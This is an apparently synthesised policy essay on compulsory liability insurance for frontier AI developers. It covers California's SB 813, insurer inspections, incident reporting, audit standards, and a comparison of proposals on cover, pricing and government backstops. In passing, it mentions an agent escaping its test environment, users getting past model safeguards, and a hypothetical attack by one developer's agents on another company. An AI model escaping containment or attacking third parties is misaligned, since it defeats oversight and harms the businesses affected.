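California's governor signed SB 813 into law on 9 September as Chapter 179, after the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August, according to the official history and text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), was written for a hearing on 1 July. Weil, however, wrote on 29 July that the bill had failed, while CSIS described it as pending. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

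An early draft of the bill would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature removed both provisions. Under the final text, an audit that follows a listed standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a good grade, but not from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year.

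### What insurers and inspectors need to see

Insurers can't inspect models that developers won't show them. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that restricted releases and near-perfect benchmark scores leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Anthropic, for example, gives only vetted organisations access to its Mythos model because it is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. This is a sensible precaution, but it also keeps most underwriters from testing the model.

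The statute should give the insurer's inspectors access to unreleased models, test results, safeguard settings and logs, under the same security rules as the developer's own staff. They could work at the developer's offices and send the underwriter a summary. The developer has to include failed and abandoned tests, since it could otherwise run a test ten times and report only the best result.

**Incident reports** need a voluntary system for routine failures and a compulsory one for severe incidents that companies prefer to hide, according to CSIS. The model for the voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year, removes names from them and gives the people who file them limited protection from penalties. Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary database, at the federal standards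 agency NIST, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

A report of an ordinary error, such as a chatbot inventing a medical code, gives an attacker nothing to use, which is why CSIS thinks AI incidents are mostly less sensitive than cyber ones. But a report on how an agent escaped its test environment or how a user got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The agency should receive those reports in full but, until the developer has fixed the weakness, share only the type of failure, the size of the loss and the safeguards in use.

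Encouraging companies to report also conflicts with helping victims prove their claims. CSIS would protect compulsory reports from freedom-of-information requests and from discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's evidence. If that protection extended to the underlying logs, a developer could hide evidence by attaching it to a report. The statute should protect only the report and let victims obtain the logs, emails and test results that existed before the developer wrote it.

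**Audit standards** let different inspectors produce comparable results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires customers to be certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and to undergo third-party evaluations every quarter. The company insures the agents it approves, so it has a reason to want a strict standard, but it also needs customers, and a strict standard could deter them. A standard for agents in commercial use wouldn't be enough for a frontier developer, whose inspectors also have to check training runs, internal use and protection against model theft.

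Legislatures have long adopted privately written standards. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes become law when a state or city adopts them. Under an AI statute, the agency could likewise adopt a dated version of a standard and review each update. Otherwise a private organisation could weaken a legal duty by editing its own document.

Supervisors need information about the insurers too. CSIS wants the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, to map which AI losses companies can and can't insure. CSIS also proposes a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London started doing this for cyber risks in 2019. Trout and colleagues say insurers should also report the number of AI policies they have sold, the premiums and the loss ratios. With those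 figures, a regulator could see whether an insurer that looks solvent has promised to cover the same model's failure under thousands of policies.

### What the enacting text must supply

The clauses below are examples for the narrow mandate on frontier developers. Another legislature might reasonably choose different numbers, but it would need to decide every point the clauses cover.

| Item | Example clause |
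|---|---|
| Authority | A federal agency decides who must insure, for what and for how much. State regulators supervise the insurers' finances. |
| Eligible insurers | Any insurer with an A rating, a developers' mutual that holds its full limits in safe assets, or the JUA. A policy doesn't count if the developer or its captive bears the insurer's loss. |
| Premiums | The insurer files its price, loss scenarios and capital costs. The regulator may reject a price that is too low to pay expected claims or too high for the risk and capital. |
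| Proof of cover | The insurer sends the agency the full policy 30 days before cover starts. Cover continues for 60 days after the insurer tells the agency that it is cancelling. |
| Operating without cover | The developer must stop the uninsured activity at once and pay twice the premium it avoided. |
| No cover on offer | If three eligible insurers refuse every developer, the agency activates the JUA within 90 days. |
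| Phase-in | $300 million of cover from 2028, $1 billion from 2029 and $2 billion from 2030. |
| Expiry | The duty to insure new activity ends after ten years unless the legislature renews it. Existing policies and liability for earlier activity continue. |

**Authority** over insurance in the United States lies largely with the states under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, unless Congress passes a law that specifically concerns insurance. An AI scheme could divide the work as nuclear law does, with a federal commission requiring proof of cover from reactor operators and states regulating insurers. A state could also act alone, but a developer might move its training elsewhere. The June federal draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for a period of three years, while leaving states in control of how people use them. It might have overridden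 a state law requiring insurance for training runs.

**Rate review** should cover prices that are too low as well as too high. Competing insurers may undercharge to win customers, while a single mutual or JUA could overcharge because developers can't buy cover elsewhere. The statute has to explicitly require insurers to file their rates, because early AI cover will probably come from the surplus lines market for unusual risks, where states generally don't review prices in advance.

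**Proof of cover** works best if other companies check it. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers that lack liability insurance. When the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply. An AI statute could bar cloud companies from supplying computing power for a large training run until the developer shows a valid insurance certificate. This wouldn't stop an uninsured developer that owns its data centres, so the agency would need the power to inspect those.

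**Penalties** for going uninsured have to cost more than insurance. The June draft's maximum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year for one continuing violation, more than the hypothetical developer's $212 million premium. But if a court imposed half the maximum, going uninsured would be cheaper. A fine also does little to deter a startup that is already close to bankruptcy, so an order to stop matters more.

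**If no insurer offers cover**, the agency must find out whether insurers are refusing the whole industry or one company. If they are refusing every developer, the JUA should step in. Until it opens, the agency could let developers set aside their own money instead of buying insurance, for at most a year, if they accept an inspector that the agency assigns. If insurers refuse only one developer because its safeguards are poor, the law should let that refusal stand, subject to a quick appeal. Otherwise, the JUA would have to cover a company that insurers had correctly identified as dangerous.

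**The phase-in** gives insurers time to build up capital and hire inspectors. It starts at $300 million because OpenAI reportedly has a policy of that size. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates, though many of them work for companies that would sell or arrange this cover. They expect the largest risks to need special institutions, possibly including a developers' mutual. If the market grows more slowly than they hope, the agency should use the JUA instead of repeatedly postponing the increases.

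**An expiry date** lets a legislature correct a scheme based on poor guesses about a new technology, but an abrupt end would leave people harmed by older models without cover. It would also tempt developers to put off forming a mutual until the law lapsed. An independent review two years before the end date, like the evaluation planned for Connecticut's pilot, would give legislators time to replace the scheme before insurers stopped offering new policies.

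## Checking published proposals for missing rules

Most published proposals specify one or two of the seven items well and leave the rest to whoever writes the bill. The table applies the test to six proposals. One is a draft regulation that the European Parliament attached to a resolution in October 2020. The others are Trout's insurance mandate for a few frontier developers, his government fee on training runs, Weil's plan for insurers to do the work of hired auditors, Ball's liability shield for certified developers, and the federal backstop that CSIS recommends.

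"Specified" means a court, underwriter or agency could apply the item as written. "Partly" means they would have to invent some of the rule, and "absent" means they would have to invent all of it.

| Item | European Parliament draft | Trout's mandate | Trout's fee | Weil's insurers | Ball's certificates | CSIS backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable party | Specified: the system's operators, each for the whole award | Partly: "a few major AI developers" | Partly: developers above a compute threshold with no number | Partly: "the developer would carry liability", but no line says which developers | Partly: certified developers escape suits over "customer misuse", and existing law covers the rest | Absent: developers should keep a stake, but no rule makes them liable |
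| Covered event | Partly: it lists the harms but leaves the list of high-risk systems to an annex | Partly: "catastrophic risks", with examples | Partly: an agency picks "various disaster scenarios" | Partly: "the harms the developer causes" | Partly: misuse needs a definition | Partly: "a defined category of foundation model failure", still to be defined |
| Required cover | Partly: enough to pay the caps for one event, with no yearly total | Specified: about $2 billion or more | Absent: no figure for where government cover starts | Partly: "a minimum amount of coverage", with no sum or method | Absent: a certificate takes the place of insurance | Partly: roughly $500 million, but nobody has to buy it |
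| Price rule | Absent: left to insurers | Partly: the insurer sets it, if necessary from crude measures such as size | Partly: an expert survey, with no rule for combining answers | Specified: insurers price from compute, evaluations and deployment | Absent: there is no premium | Absent: premiums "are not addressed directly" |
| Payer above the limit | Specified: nobody, so awards shrink | Partly: his separate fee would bring in the government | Specified: the government | Partly: he lists several options and doesn't choose | Absent: victims can pursue only the misuser | Partly: the government, with no upper limit |
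| Conditions on conduct | Absent: it covers only liability and insurance | Partly: insurers may refuse a developer that lacks basic protections | Partly: developers must answer the survey before training | Partly: cover can depend on fixes, but the plan doesn't say whether victims still get paid | Specified: pass the audits, and avoid recklessness, deceit and gross negligence | Absent: verification is a separate recommendation |
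| Institutions | Partly: the Commission updates the list, but nobody checks the insurance | Partly: no captives, and preferably a mutual | Partly: an agency "such as the Department of Homeland Security" | Partly: "the US government" | Specified: a public commission licenses the certifiers | Partly: "a defined certification authority", with no name |

Only seven of the 42 marks are "specified". The price rule is missing most often, from three of the six proposals. Ball's omission is reasonable because he isn't proposing insurance. CSIS leaves premiums out deliberately, arguing that adequate ones will follow once insurers have better data on losses and can verify what their customers do. That may work for the layer that private insurers sell. But the government has no competitors to keep its price accurate, and it will collect nothing unless the statute requires it to.

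None of the proposals fully defines the event it covers. Leung and colleagues found the same gap in the financial products that could spread AI losses. Catastrophe bonds lack a trigger that measures AI failures, and it would be hard to define which parts of insurers' business count as AI-related for a reinsurance pool.

### The European Parliament's draft: precise and far too small

The Parliament's draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, so they couldn't have avoided liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. This covered two kinds of operator. A "frontend" operator has some control over the risk and benefits from running the system, as a hospital with a diagnostic tool does. A "backend" operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, as the developer of a hosted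 model might. Operators of AI systems not on the high-risk list would have been liable only if they were at fault, but they would have had to prove that they weren't.

The draft would have capped what operators owed at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. Each cap covered everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If 50 people died, their families would share at most €2 million, an average of €40,000 per death. Operators would have had to carry enough insurance to pay these sums.

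The draft is specific enough to calculate what a real developer would owe. In the earlier example, Hugging Face could prove a loss of $8 million from the attack by OpenAI's agents. Under the draft, OpenAI would owe at most €1 million of that, and only if the annex listed its agents as high-risk and the losses were of a kind the draft covered.

The calculation is ambiguous when one fault causes many losses. Suppose the invented developer runs its own agents, and they do €1 million of damage to the property of each of 5,000 businesses. The developer owes €1 million in total, or €200 per business, if this counts as one operation, and €5 billion if it counts as 5,000. The draft didn't define "operation" or require a total amount of cover for the year, so an insurer couldn't tell whether a compliant policy had to pay €1 million or €5 billion.

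The draft is more complete than most of the academic proposals, but its caps would remove nearly all the deterrent in the case of a frontier model. They would suit a cleaning robot or a delivery drone, which can hurt only a few people at a time.

The draft never became a bill, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to introduce legislation. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive. Neither contained strict liability for operators or compulsory insurance. The AI Liability Directive would have required the Commission to review after some years whether both were needed, but the Commission withdrew it before it became law. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has proposed rebuilding the abandoned liability rules, though CSIS sees no sign that this or any similar proposal is gaining support.

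### Three tiers of insurance

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, a working paper from April that a law journal later published, proposes three layers of cover for frontier AI:

1. Developers must buy private liability insurance.
2. An industry-run pool absorbs "recurring, non-catastrophic losses".
3. The federal government reinsures the rarest and largest losses.

Stetler draws on nuclear and terrorism insurance, and on federal support for crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice cover. He argues that regulation, litigation and voluntary guidelines are inadequate for risks that are so uncertain and widespread, and that a public financial system could also detect new threats earlier. Safety practices would become conditions that insurers can check, so the government wouldn't need to predict which models are dangerous in order to license them.

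The amount a developer would owe depends on where each tier ends. Suppose a private policy pays the first $300 million of the invented developer's $5 billion loss. If the law counts the remaining $4.7 billion as non-catastrophic, the pool pays it, and five equal members owe $940 million each. If the law counts it as catastrophic, the government pays, and the developers owe nothing beyond any reinsurance fee. A statute therefore must set the boundary between the second and third tiers in dollars.

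The second tier also needs a rule for sharing costs. Suppose the pool pays for all the $100 million accidents of five developers like the invented one. Its expected cost is $50 million a year, or $10 million per member. If one developer paid for the $4 million safety programme that halves its chance of such an accident, the pool would save $5 million a year. With equal contributions, that developer would get back only $1 million. Insurers find recurring losses easiest to price, so it would make more sense to leave them in the first tier, where a developer's premium can depend on its own record. The nuclear pool instead covers rare accidents whose costs exceed a private policy's limit.

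Federal reinsurance, like the terrorism programme, covers only insured losses, so the government can never pay more than $300 million behind a $300 million policy. Trout prefers a direct government indemnity, partly because it lets the government act on the developer's incentives without going through an insurer. Weil and Arnold's objection to insurance without liability also applies here, because compulsory cover pays victims only what the developer owes under some other rule.

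### Henson's nuclear model for hospitals and cars

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also starts from the Price-Anderson Act but considers a wider range of technology, including autonomous vehicles and software that manages risk in health care. She argues that the harm AI does is too varied and unpredictable to price by the usual methods, so commercial insurers will offer too little cover and victims will go unpaid. Nuclear power once looked just as promising and unpredictable. Her article develops a framework for government-backed insurance, along with a pricing model and oversight for it.

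The scheme needs its own pricing model because nuclear prices would be far too low. A nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of private cover. With the same limit, an insurer would expect to pay $12.6 million a year for the invented developer's accidents, before any charge for capital or expenses. If the government copied the nuclear rate, it would expect to lose $11.5 million a year on that developer.

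Wider scope also makes premiums harder to set, because a hospital tool and a self-driving car fail in different ways and at different rates. An insurer can count a self-driving car's crashes per million miles, but it has no past losses from which to calculate the probability that a frontier developer will cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. The scheme therefore has to give someone the authority to supply that number.

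Henson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, a later article on private cover, that lawsuits over harm from algorithms make demand for specialised insurance inevitable, even if its "precise contours, scope, and pricing remain uncertain". An insurer can accept that uncertainty because it can change its policy every year, but a government that must sell cover to everyone needs at least a method for setting the price.

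### Repairing a gap with one clause

The CSIS backstop shows how little text a missing price rule can take. Congress could add a clause like this one:

> By 1 October each year, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall publish the amount the government should expect to pay for each developer's accidents in the following year. Each developer shall pay one and a half times its amount by 1 January. The Center shall revise a developer's amount within 30 days if an inspector confirms that a change in safeguards has raised or lowered it.

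With $500 million of private cover and a $25 billion industry layer, the government would owe $174.5 billion of the hypothetical developer's largest loss. That loss has a 0.02% chance of happening each year, so the government's expected payment is $34.9 million a year and the fee is about $52 million. If the developer adopts the $30 million safety measure that prevents the loss, the fee falls to zero, which saves more than the measure costs. Without the clause, the developer would pay the government nothing and have little reason to adopt the measure.

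The clause specifies who sets the price, what evidence they use, and when the price has to fall, but it doesn't improve the evidence. If the Center's estimate of the probability is ten times too low, the fee is about $5 million, and the developer won't buy the measure.

### What an agency can add later

The Center could work out the probability after the law passed, but it couldn't decide that developers should pay one and a half times the expected cost, because that multiple determines how much risk taxpayers accept for free. Most of the gaps in the proposals involve both an estimate like the first and a choice like the second.

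| Gap | An agency can supply | The legislature has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in Trout's fee | The number of operations, updated yearly | Whether to cover the few largest developers or every model above a fixed level of danger |
| Minimum cover in Weil's plan | The sum for each level of capability | Whether a developer that can't buy cover must stop |
| "Customer misuse" in Ball's plan | Examples of what counts | Whether victims of misuse lose their claim against the developer |
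| Trigger for the CSIS backstop | The evidence and forms needed to certify an event | Whether taxpayers pay, and up to what sum |
| High-risk list in the Parliament's draft | New entries | The caps |

The items in the right-hand column determine who bears a loss, and courts often won't let an agency decide that by itself. US agencies can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. EU law similarly lets the legislature delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law to the Commission. Adding a type of drone to an annex might count as non-essential, but raising a cap from €2 million to €2 billion probably wouldn't.

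### The case for leaving matters open

A precise rule can still miss models it should cover. Ball points out that many thresholds written before 2025 defined frontier models in ways that left out the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He adds that developers already change their models almost weekly and that future systems may learn continuously, so a law that places duties on "the model" could end up regulating something that no longer exists as a fixed object. He would place the duties on the company instead.

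Trout calls AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book. Nobody knows enough to regulate a new technology well, and by the time they do, people depend on it and it is hard to change. Trout thinks insurance partly solves this problem because insurers can revise prices and conditions as they learn.

Some scholars think legislators needn't hurry. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. If they are right, detailed rules on policy wording might only hinder that market.

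When a legislature leaves a question open, contracts, insurers or courts usually answer it. CSIS describes the United Kingdom, where the law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product and contracts settle much of the liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes at 12 months of a customer's fees, so a customer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $1 million can recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. In the United States, the company that drafts the standard insurance exclusions for generative AI confirmed in July that it was considering new ones for AI agents. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, so Meta learned what its policies covered only after the claims had arrived.

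Legislators have three common ways to write a rule now and change it later.

**Indexed thresholds** can adjust for steady change without a new vote. Ball puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means five times as much ability from the same computing power, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 4 × 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering models of the same ability. Indexing wouldn't have caught the reasoning models, because the number of operations in the main training run was no longer a good measure of their ability.

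**Delegated rules** can deal with such changes. For instance, they could let an agency add developers to the scheme based on capability tests. But they work only if the agency acts, and the launch regulator still uses a per-casualty figure it chose in 1988. Delegation therefore works best with a deadline and a default. For example, if the agency doesn't publish a new minimum for cover by October, last year's minimum could rise by a fixed percentage.

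**Review dates** let a legislature correct its mistakes. Trout suggests that a government scheme could shift more of the risk to private companies as they become able to carry it, instead of simply expiring. But a review can't undo everything done under the old rule. If a lenient law lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights in 2028, a stricter law in 2030 can't recall them. Developers that have built their businesses around a liability shield will also lobby to keep it.

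Under any of these methods, a legislature must still decide who pays before the review, because an accident could happen first. There is little political pressure to do so. Leung and colleagues judge a federal backstop the hardest option to enact soon, because no large AI loss has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one. A legislature that isn't ready to choose permanently could enact a temporary rule, for example that before 2030 the developer pays until its money runs out and the government then covers medical costs and lost wages up to $1 million per person. The legislature should also state that anyone harmed while the temporary rule applies keeps their claim under it after the rule changes.
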